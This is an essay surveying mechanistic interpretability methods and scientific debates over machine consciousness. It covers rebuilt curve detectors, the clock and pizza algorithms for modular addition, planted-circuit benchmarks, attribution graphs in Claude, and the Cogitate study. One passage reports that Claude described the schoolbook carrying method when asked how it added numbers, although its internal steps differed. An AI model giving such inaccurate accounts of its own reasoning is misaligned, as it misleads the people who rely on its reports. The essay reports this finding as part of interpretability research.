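In this account, the first layer detects edges at various angles. Later neurons combine the edges into rough lines, then into lines and slight curves, and finally into full curves. At each stage, a neuron gives positive weight to simpler shapes that lie along the shape it detects. A detector for the top of a circle, for instance, responds to a line sloping up on the left, a flat line in the middle and a line sloping down on the right. Detectors for other orientations are rotated copies of this one, so anyone who understands one largely understands them all.

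One of the researchers wrote a short program that filled in the weights of a blank network from this description, without looking at InceptionV1's weights. The resulting network had hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 weights. The team then showed both networks artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded roughly as InceptionV1's did.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, concludes that the researchers had correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 is organised. The rebuild supports the account, because a program written from a badly mistaken description would probably not have produced working curve detectors. But the handmade neurons worked less well than the originals on the colours and textures of real photographs. The account therefore explained how the network recognises a curve's shape but left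 out whatever makes the original detectors robust.

It also left out some detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over several neurons, and found curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covers. Rebuilding the ten known neurons could not have revealed these detectors, because the researchers compared each handmade neuron only with its natural counterpart.

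The general design may be common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that vision transformers, which have a very different architecture, also build curve detectors from line detectors.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do the same with 113 instead of 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised those, but it could answer nearly all the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

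The researchers concluded that the network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. It uses several circles, each with a whole number k called its frequency. On each circle, the number a sits at an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents that angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two inputs using the rules

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

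sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, using

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

It adds up these scores over all its frequencies and picks the c with the highest total.

Suppose a is 50 and b is 80. Their sum is 130, and 130 − 113 = 17. On the circle with k = 14, the number 50 is 22/113 of the way round and 80 is 103/113 of the way round. Adding these fractions gives 125/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 12/113, the position of 17 on the circle.

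The same thing happens on every circle. When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, so each term is

cos(2πk × 113/113) = cos(2πk) = 1,

because k full turns lead back to the start. For any other answer, a + b − c is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by k cannot make it one, so every term is less than 1. The network relied on five frequencies, and the table gives their contributions for the right answer and two wrong ones.

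| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why one circle would be risky. With k = 14, eight steps go 112/113 of the way round, so 17 and 25 are neighbours and their scores are almost tied. The other circles separate them. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

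### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that turn numbers into internal activity contained only six substantial frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The sixth is another example of information that a probe could detect but the network hardly uses. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers depended almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The activity along those directions was close to what the addition rules predict.

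They then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss on the −ln p scale used for Centaur, where lower is better.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

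Assigning all 113 answers the same probability would give a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than an even guess. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss noticeably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the table are tiny in absolute terms because the network already gave each correct answer a probability close to 1. They suggest that the parts outside the account added a little noise.

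These internal tests matter more than whether the formula gives the right answers, because schoolbook addition, followed by subtracting 113 when necessary, gives the same answers. Replacing neurons with formulas tests whether the proposed steps can substitute for the actual ones. It is only a partial rebuild, because 79 neurons stayed as they were.

The account also helped the researchers find a gradual change during training that the test scores did not show. The network suddenly began to answer new questions correctly, but when the researchers removed the five frequencies from earlier versions of the network, they found that it had come to depend on them gradually, well before then. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since analysed mathematically how training produces such circles in a two-layer network.

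### Clocks and pizzas

A network may do modular addition perfectly by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 instead of 113. Some used the method just described, called the Clock in the paper, and others used one called the Pizza.

The Pizza method also starts with numbers around a circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4. If a straight line joins the two numbers in each pair, the midpoints of all three lie on the line that runs from 2, through the centre, to 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so a network can average the two points and work out which line the average is on. This takes only sums and absolute values, which the ordinary layers of a network handle easily, whereas the Clock method has to multiply its inputs together.

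The method has a weakness. The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. So is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the first pair should give 4 and the second 6. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The Pizza's score for an answer c is therefore

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

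Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell two perfectly accurate networks apart. One was a standard transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to weight all positions equally. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the score for the right answer varied for reasons other than the distance between a and b. The standard network got 0.85, as expected of a Clock, and the one with fixed attention got 0.17, as expected of a Pizza. They also cut each network down to three circles. The Clock network still answered every question correctly, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, and to 32.8% with only one circle.

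With only one circle kept in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's scores. The Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza might have taken the 75% as support for the Clock and attributed the rest to noise. By the law of likelihood, the 99% is strong evidence for the Pizza partly because there was a specific rival to compare it with.

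The method a network learned depended on how much it could use attention and how wide its layers were, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods. Some networks seemed to combine both methods, and some, especially deeper ones, didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all. An account correct for one network can therefore be wrong for another that learned the same task from the same examples.

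*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract procedure lies behind these varied solutions. Even if that is true, the Clock and the Pizza can still be different methods. Similarly, the owl's row of cells and the stopwatch both measure a time gap, but an experimenter who wants to predict the effect of damaging one part needs to know which of them the owl has.

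### Networks with planted programs

Nobody has a known correct explanation of a naturally trained network to compare a proposed explanation with. Jonas and Kording could make that comparison for a microprocessor because they already knew how it worked, and researchers can now make transformers whose workings are known for the same purpose.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each letter with a 1 if it is an "x" and a 0 otherwise, and an attention layer then averages the marks. A method for finding mechanisms should find each step in its layer.

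Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, with mostly zero weights and a separate space for each variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training them to fit the same variables into less space. A compressed network that sorted numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its activity no longer matched the original's at every layer. The original showed where each number should go by switching on one of several units, while the compressed version seemed to store this position as a single quantity. The encoding changed even though the training rewarded the network for matching the original at each layer. As a result, the known program was no longer an exact account of the compressed network.

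Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, dealt with this by training new networks to respond to internal changes as the planted program does. For example, given "xa", the program that counts x's produces the marks 1 and 0 and ends with 1/2. Given "aa", it produces 0 and 0. If someone runs it on "xa" but swaps in the marks from "aa", it should answer 0. During training, the researchers made the same swap in the network and corrected the network whenever its answer differed from the program's.

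That isn't quite enough, because parts outside the planted circuit might also help compute the output without anyone noticing. So they also swapped the activity of those parts and penalised any change in the output. This produced 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task in GPT-2. The weights of these networks are much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights of compiled networks are.

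Gupta and colleagues then tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tries removing each connection in turn and discards those that hardly affect the output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. A faster method, which estimates each connection's importance from how the output would respond to tiny changes, did poorly, but a more careful version came close to ACDC. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits people had worked out by hand, were much less conclusive.

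A method that fails to find a planted program probably can't be trusted on a network where the answer is unknown. Success is weaker evidence, because each of these networks does one task with one circuit, while a large language model has many circuits that may overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

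When researchers plant a program in a network, they have one right answer to look for. In a network that has learned by itself, several different accounts may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or". Its output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are many ways to work this out from simpler steps, such as

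(A or B) and not (A and B),

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections that still give the right outputs when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85 circuits with no error by the usual measure, which is the share of inputs on which a circuit disagrees with the whole network. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logical steps, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

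Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They tested each place with swaps like the ones in *InterpBench*. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. Intervention tests had exposed many false leads from correlations, but they didn't single out one mechanism here either.

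The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one reading. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these results are less worrying than they seem. Adding an idle neuron to a working circuit may produce a second working circuit, but the explanation is essentially the same. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there are few ways to expose a wrong account. The circle account of modular addition had to hold for 12,769 questions, each with 113 possible answers. But the researchers' two procedures for exclusive or really are different, and choosing the smallest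 circuit didn't settle which explanation was correct in their experiments.

Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for alternatives. Large language models perform many functions, but they are also enormous, and these experiments can't show whether the number of functions or the size of the network has the stronger effect.

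Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any account that works. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Understanding how the network works requires stricter tests. One suggestion is to require an account to cover all of the network's internal states, or to show that the parts it leaves out make no difference.

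Ayonrinde and Jaburi, on the other hand, argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Both sides can agree about the physical facts, since every weight in these networks is known. They disagree about whether those facts make one shorter description *the* mechanism. Researchers who study brains face the same difficulty, and they also lack a complete list of weights.

### Replacing parts of a language model

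Nobody could write a large language model's weights by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for the curve detectors. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic described how a computer can build a more readable substitute for part of such a model.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and ordinary layers, which process it. The researchers trained a second network, with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the ordinary layers. They then replaced the original layers with this network and called the result a replacement model.

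In a small model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next word or piece of a word as the original about half the time. Small errors at one layer carry into the next and build up. That figure also overstates how much of the model's reasoning the replacement captures, because many next words are easy to guess. The replacement keeps the original attention layers, so even a perfect score would leave part of the model unexplained.

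To study a particular prompt, the researchers made the rebuilt model match the original exactly. They added a correction at each layer for whatever the features had missed, and fixed the attention to what it had been in the original run. These steps guarantee the same output, so the match is no evidence that the account is right. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

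For example, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would have been unlikely to respond that way.

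They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer, and another worked out its last digit, 5, by modular addition with 10 in place of 113. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, so the description was behaviourally faithful, but it didn't match the steps in the graph.

The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only part of the mechanism. Because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to that word. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers added a partial remedy that explains attention in terms of pairs of features. Each graph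 also describes only one prompt, and the model may use a different route for another.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to take apart. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers that they had trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections has few possible causes and effects, so its role should be easier to trace.

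The researchers gave the models simple tasks and, for each task, removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a chosen standard. They replaced the activity of each removed part with its average, so it could no longer carry information about the specific input. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models equally good at predicting code.

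One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the right mark. Python allows single or double quotes, but the two ends must match. The circuit for this task has one neuron that detects a quotation mark and another that detects which kind it is. An attention layer later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and deleting the circuit's few connections made the model fail.

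That is close to the standard for a rebuild, because it shows that these parts are enough for the task and that the model depends on them. It is more convincing than the 85 exclusive-or circuits, because deleting one of several interchangeable circuits should do little harm. But the circuit accounts for only one small skill. For more complicated tasks, such as tracking what kind of data a variable holds, the researchers could only partly explain the circuits.

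The researchers also tested a prediction on a second task, judging how deeply a list is nested. The circuit they found averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. If that is right, a long enough stretch of text should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Someone who only counted correct answers on ordinary examples would have had no particular reason to test such long texts.

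Gao and colleagues estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. They are also different models from the ones people use, and Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's design can change the procedure it learns. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems.

Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate each model's activity into the other's. In early tests, they changed a feature in the sparse model, translated the change, and found that the ordinary model's behaviour shifted in the expected direction. If this works for larger models, researchers could take an explanation from the readable sparse model and test it by intervening in the ordinary one.

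## Can either method explain consciousness?

The handmade curve detectors had to respond to curves, and Webb's robot had to find the cricket's song, so anyone could check whether they worked. There is no agreed behavior that would show a machine is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like for it to taste coffee or feel pain. A machine that complains of pain may be in pain, or it may only be producing the sentence, and researchers disagree about what else it would have to do to show which is true.

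Researchers who measure minds have a similar problem. They can record brain activity but not the experience itself, so they have to infer what people experience from what they say or do.

### Comparing what people see with what they miss

Neuroscientists usually define a neural correlate of consciousness as the smallest set of neural events that is enough for a particular experience. To look for one, they try to change the experience without changing the stimulus. For example, they flash a word for a few hundredths of a second, then show a pattern that masks it. With the right timing, people see the word on some trials and miss it on others, and the researchers compare brain activity between the two kinds of trial.

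Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the typical result. A stimulus that people miss sets off a brief wave of brain activity. When people see the stimulus, activity suddenly grows about a quarter of a second later, spreads to the front of the brain and many other areas, and lasts. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition.

But trials on which people see the word differ from the others in more than experience. People are more likely to notice a word if they are already paying attention, and afterwards they may memorise it, think about it and report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone pays attention on 50 of 100 trials, and sees the word on 80% of those but only 20% of the others. They were then paying attention on 40 of the 50 trials on which they saw the word, and on 10 of the 50 on which they missed it. A brain region that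 is active exactly when they pay attention, but contributes nothing to experience, would be active on 80% of the seen trials and 20% of the unseen ones. Researchers could easily mistake it for a neural correlate of consciousness.

Asking people to report what they see can also complicate the measurements. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people patterns that moved in a different direction for each eye. People shown such patterns see one for a few seconds, then the other, and their eyes involuntarily follow whichever they see, so the researchers could tell what they were seeing without asking. When people no longer had to report the switches, much of the frontal brain activity that had accompanied the switches disappeared. *Emergent flow theory* describes a similar dispute over the P3b, a late brain wave that researchers have linked to ignition but that may only reflect the task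 of reporting.

### Two theories tested on 256 people

The largest attempt to get past these problems was a collaboration known as Cogitate. Supporters of two rival theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and neutral researchers collected the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

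According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and a quantity called phi measures this ability. The theory's supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role in this theory.

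The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, so only some of the pictures mattered to the task. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where brain activity occurs, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which shows its timing more precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

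Both theories predicted that a program could tell what a person was seeing from activity in the brain region each theory links to consciousness, whether or not what the person saw mattered to the task. With the electrodes, a program could distinguish faces from objects more than 95% of the time using the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use activity in the back to tell which of three ways a face was turned. It could not do this using the prefrontal cortex, except with magnetoencephalography, where it scored 35% against 33% for guessing and may have picked up signals leaking from the back. People plainly see which way a face is turned, so this is a problem for the theory that the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast everything they are conscious of.

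The two theories made different predictions about timing. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted one burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the person's experience changes at both moments. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. But information about which way a face was turned faded from the back after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for another second, which is a problem for integrated information theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that workspace theory predicted, although the same analysis found such pairs in visual areas.

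That theory had also predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain that respond to simple features and those that respond to faces or objects. The researchers didn't find it, and they consider this the most direct challenge to the theory. Workspace theory had predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects. The measure the researchers had chosen in advance didn't show this either, but another measure they tried afterwards did.

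### The replies to Cogitate

Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the results overall favour the back of the brain. They blamed the missing synchrony on sparse recordings, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

The reply from the other camp, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, points out that the prefrontal cortex did respond when pictures appeared, even pictures that didn't matter to the task. It adds that participants could clearly see every picture, so the study could not test the theory's main claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

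Ferrante and colleagues deliberately chose clearly visible pictures. If an activity is necessary for seeing a picture, it should be there whenever people see one, and a faint stimulus can't explain its absence. The design is therefore good for refuting claims about what consciousness requires but poor for confirming them, because activity that accompanies a visible picture may have nothing to do with experience. If the lack of unseen pictures makes the failures inconclusive, as workspace theory's defenders argue, it also weakens the successes they list in the same reply.

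Cogitate tested where and when brain activity should occur, not the ideas of integration or broadcasting themselves, so both theories can survive by changing their claims about the brain. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice. Workspace theory now makes no strong prediction about what happens when a stimulus vanishes, so neither a second burst of activity nor its absence would count for or against the theory.

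A more distinctive prediction of integrated information theory is that differences in the connections between neurons should distort the space a person sees, even where the neurons are inactive. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of this around the blind spot, the patch of each eye that has no light receptors. Few other theories predict such a distortion, so finding it would be much better evidence for the theory than finding activity at the back of the brain.

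An intervention might not show which theory is right. Supporters of integrated information theory predict that a person would still see faces if researchers switched off their prefrontal cortex. But that person might be unable to say so, or to decide to press a button, and their failure to report seeing a face would be compatible with both theories.

### A program that can't describe its colours

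Builders can try to explain what people *say* about their experience, which is easier than explaining the experience itself. For instance, people say they can't put the redness of red into words, and builders can check whether a program produces such statements. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a program that produces three of them. Muehlhauser chose the theories to try out, and Buck Shlegeris wrote the code.

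The program stores each colour it "experiences" as a number from 0 to 255. A separate theorem prover answers questions about the colours using only the differences between the numbers. If the program has experienced colours 20, 30 and 90, the theorem prover can answer that the first is more similar to the second than to the third, because the differences are 10 and 70. Asked whether the first colour is 20, it replies that it doesn't know. It assumes that each colour has a definite value, but has no information about what that value is or why it is unavailable. This is a simple version of the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that colours seem impossible to describe because the brain loses information on the way to the systems that produce speech.

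The second statement is that someone else might see green where you see red, without either of you ever noticing. If another program stored every colour 100 places further round, its numbers for the three colours would be 120, 130 and 190, with the same differences between them. The first program has only the information that other programs experience the same differences between colours, so when asked whether they must experience the same colours, it answers that they might or might not.

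The third is that people can be wrong about the world but not about their own experience. Here the program uses an idea from the philosopher François Kammerer. Suppose people assume that someone having an illusion of a tomato is in the same mental state as someone really seeing one, but with no tomato there. Then someone having an illusion of an *experience* of red would be in the same state as someone really having that experience, but without having it. But being in that state is having the experience. The theorem prover derives this contradiction and, from it, the conclusion that such an illusion is impossible.

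These are how-possibly explanations of three things people say. They are weaker than the grid-cell networks in one respect, because Shlegeris wrote the assumptions that lead to each answer, whereas the grids emerged from training. Building the program also taught its makers little. Muehlhauser had guessed that trying to program the mechanisms would show about one in five to be incoherent or to have a much simpler alternative, but he lowered that estimate after trying a few. Most of the work went into translating ideas into a form the theorem prover could handle, and the prover couldn't express a belief that someone holds by default but would give up after hearing an argument. Muehlhauser and Shlegeris decided not to continue.

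How much a better version could explain depends on what needs explaining, which is disputed. Illusionists think experiences only seem to have private, indescribable qualities, so the task is to explain why they seem that way. They would consider a program that reproduced all of people's judgments about these qualities, not just three, a candidate for a complete explanation. Researchers would still have to check whether human brains lose information in the same places as the program.

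Realists think that the qualities exist, so a program that explains only why people talk about them leaves out the main thing. According to the website Reducing Suffering, its own similar program doesn't explain what thoughts are. But realists can't ignore these programs, because if people would insist that their experiences have indescribable qualities whether or not those qualities exist, then by the law of likelihood their insistence is no evidence that the qualities exist. A realist can reply that we know our own experience directly, without inferring it from what we say. Chalmers, a realist, has said that scientists and philosophers of every persuasion should be able to support research into why people make these judgments.

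### Workspaces by design and by accident

Other builders start from a theory of consciousness and try to implement the mechanism it describes in a machine. In 2025 Hugo Chateau-Laurent and Rufin VanRullen built a small network with a global workspace that learned to add. One module took in numbers, another added one, and a third gave the answer. A controller learned to pass information between them through the workspace, so the network could add 3 to 5 by sending 5 through the second module three times. It handled new sums better than standard networks did. This is evidence that a workspace is useful for chaining simple steps, but hardly anyone would say the network was conscious of the numbers it added.

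Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a workspace can also appear without anyone designing it. Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity that, on average across many contexts, made the model likely to say a particular word. They called this set of patterns the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer.

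While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers then replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc, rather than the peseta, as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space patterns damaged flexible reasoning but left most routine abilities intact.

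Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. Independent support for their theory comes from properties that Anthropic's researchers hadn't selected for, such as the model using the J-space patterns in reasoning but not in routine prediction. The model's ability to report what is in the J-space isn't independent support, because the researchers selected the patterns for being reportable. After the two neuroscientists asked about ignition, the researchers gave the model ambiguous evidence. Its early layers represented both possibilities, and the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one.

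The model also differs clearly from a brain. The J-space seems to hold about six separate ideas, though usually only one or two in a layer, while people can keep three or four in mind. Information passes through the layers in one direction and loops back only when the model takes its own last word as input. The model has no body, and it doesn't form lasting memories from a conversation.

Suppose that future experiments remove most of these differences. According to the workspace theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine with a suitable workspace would be conscious. Illusionists could accept that conclusion, since they aren't looking for a further ingredient. Some realists would say that the machine shows how a brain makes information available for speech and reasoning, but not why this feels like anything. Dehaene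 and Naccache expect others to argue that Claude has a workspace and obviously isn't conscious, so a workspace can't be enough. More experiments on the machine wouldn't settle whether it supports the theory or refutes it, because the two sides agree about how the machine works.

### The unfolding argument

According to integrated information theory, a network in which signals travel only one way has zero phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, so it isn't conscious, however intelligently it behaves. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that this makes the theory either false or untestable.

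Their argument relies on the fact that a network without feedback can copy the outputs of one with feedback. Take a single unit that keeps half of its previous activity and adds each new input:

s(t) = 0.5 × s(t − 1) + x(t).

If the inputs are 4, 2 and 1, its activity is 4, then 4, then 3. We can "unfold" this unit into three units in a row, one for each moment. The first receives 4 and passes on half, which is 2. The second adds its input of 2 to make 4, and again passes on half. The third adds 1 to make 3. The answer is the same, but no unit affects itself or an earlier one. Longer tasks need more units, and the same method works for any network running for a limited time.

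The argument then goes as follows:

1. Scientists find out about experience from what people, or other systems, say and do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that says and does the same.
3. According to integrated information theory, the first may be conscious but the second can't be.
4. If we trust what the second network says about its experience, the theory is false. If we don't, no report can test the theory.

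*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that measuring neural correlates can't confirm a theory of this kind.

Marius Usher replied in 2021 that the two networks are equivalent only while nobody interferes with them. In the example, cutting the feedback connection leaves only the latest input, so the answer is 1. Cutting the first connection in the unfolded version gives 2. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks feedback makes no difference to how a system works, and it means researchers can find out which kind of network a brain is. But it doesn't tell them which kind is conscious, because damaging a network only gives them another output.

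Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues rejected the premise that the science of consciousness must rest on behaviour. Supporters of integrated information theory start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered that science needs measurements, and that researchers can measure an experience only through reports and brain activity.

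The problem may extend beyond one theory. In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel consider any theory that predicts experience from what happens inside a system, while scientists infer that experience from reports. If the inside can change while the reports stay the same, the theory's predictions will sometimes contradict the reports, so the theory is already refuted. If the theory makes experience depend strictly on reports, its predictions can never conflict with them, so nothing could refute it. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that the first half of this dilemma does not apply to a broad class of theories that identify consciousness with a function.

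A more modest approach is to assume that healthy, wide-awake people are usually right about whether they have seen a face, and to compare theories by studying those people, as Cogitate did. A theory could do well in this comparison and still be wrong about unfolded networks, because no human brain is one. The assumption therefore makes theories of human consciousness testable but offers little help with machines.

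### Judging a machine by its workings or its behaviour

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues proposed assessing whether AI systems might be conscious by examining how they work. They took the main scientific theories of consciousness and listed the computational features important to each, such as a global workspace, feedback or a system's ability to monitor itself. They then checked which of these indicators existing systems had. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate.

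Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, object that this approach requires two things researchers lack, an agreed theory of which computations matter and the ability to see whether a machine performs them. They also point out that scientists arrived at those theories by explaining human behaviour, without being able to read the brain's computations. Their alternative, the behavioural inference principle, is to attribute consciousness to a system if doing so is useful for explaining and predicting what it does. If C stands for being conscious and B for some behaviour,

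P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before hearing a machine talk we give it a 5% chance of being conscious, and that a conscious machine would converse fluently with a probability of 0.9. In 1990 we might have given an unconscious machine only 1 chance in 1,000 of doing so. The probability that a fluent machine is conscious would then have been

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.00095) ≈ 98%.

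Today we know that training on human text produces fluent conversation. If an unconscious machine would manage it with a probability of 0.8, the answer is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.76) ≈ 5.6%.

Taking into account how easily training alone could produce the behaviour also helps guard against the ascription fallacy. Palminteri and Wu think current language models are very probably not conscious, and they want tests that an unconscious system would be likely to fail.

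Palminteri and Wu criticize the indicator approach for treating certain computations as necessary. This is a little unfair, because Butlin and colleagues use indicators to raise or lower a probability. The complaint about seeing inside AI systems is also becoming weaker, since Anthropic's experiments gave the indicator approach new evidence about Claude without any change in how Claude behaved. Palminteri and Wu can also take account of such evidence, but mainly in the starting probability, P(C), which they don't say how to calculate.

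Unfolded networks are also a problem for their principle. They dismiss an older thought experiment, a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a vast table, because nobody could build the table and searching it would take too long. An unfolded network is much more practical, since its size grows only in proportion to how long it has to run. If one behaved like a conscious system for an hour, their principle would favour calling it conscious, unless its design had already given us a reason for doubt.

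Tests borrowed from medicine could combine the two kinds of evidence. Dehaene and Naccache suggest giving Claude a version of a test that doctors have used with unresponsive patients. After hearing the sequence AAAAB many times, a person who has grasped the whole pattern expects the B, although it breaks the run of As. A brain can react to the break itself even in sleep or coma, but learning the whole pattern seems to require consciousness. Researchers infer this by comparing people who are awake with people who aren't. A language model would probably pass because it was trained to predict sequences. Researchers can't make the same comparison for language models, since no model is known to be conscious or known not to be.
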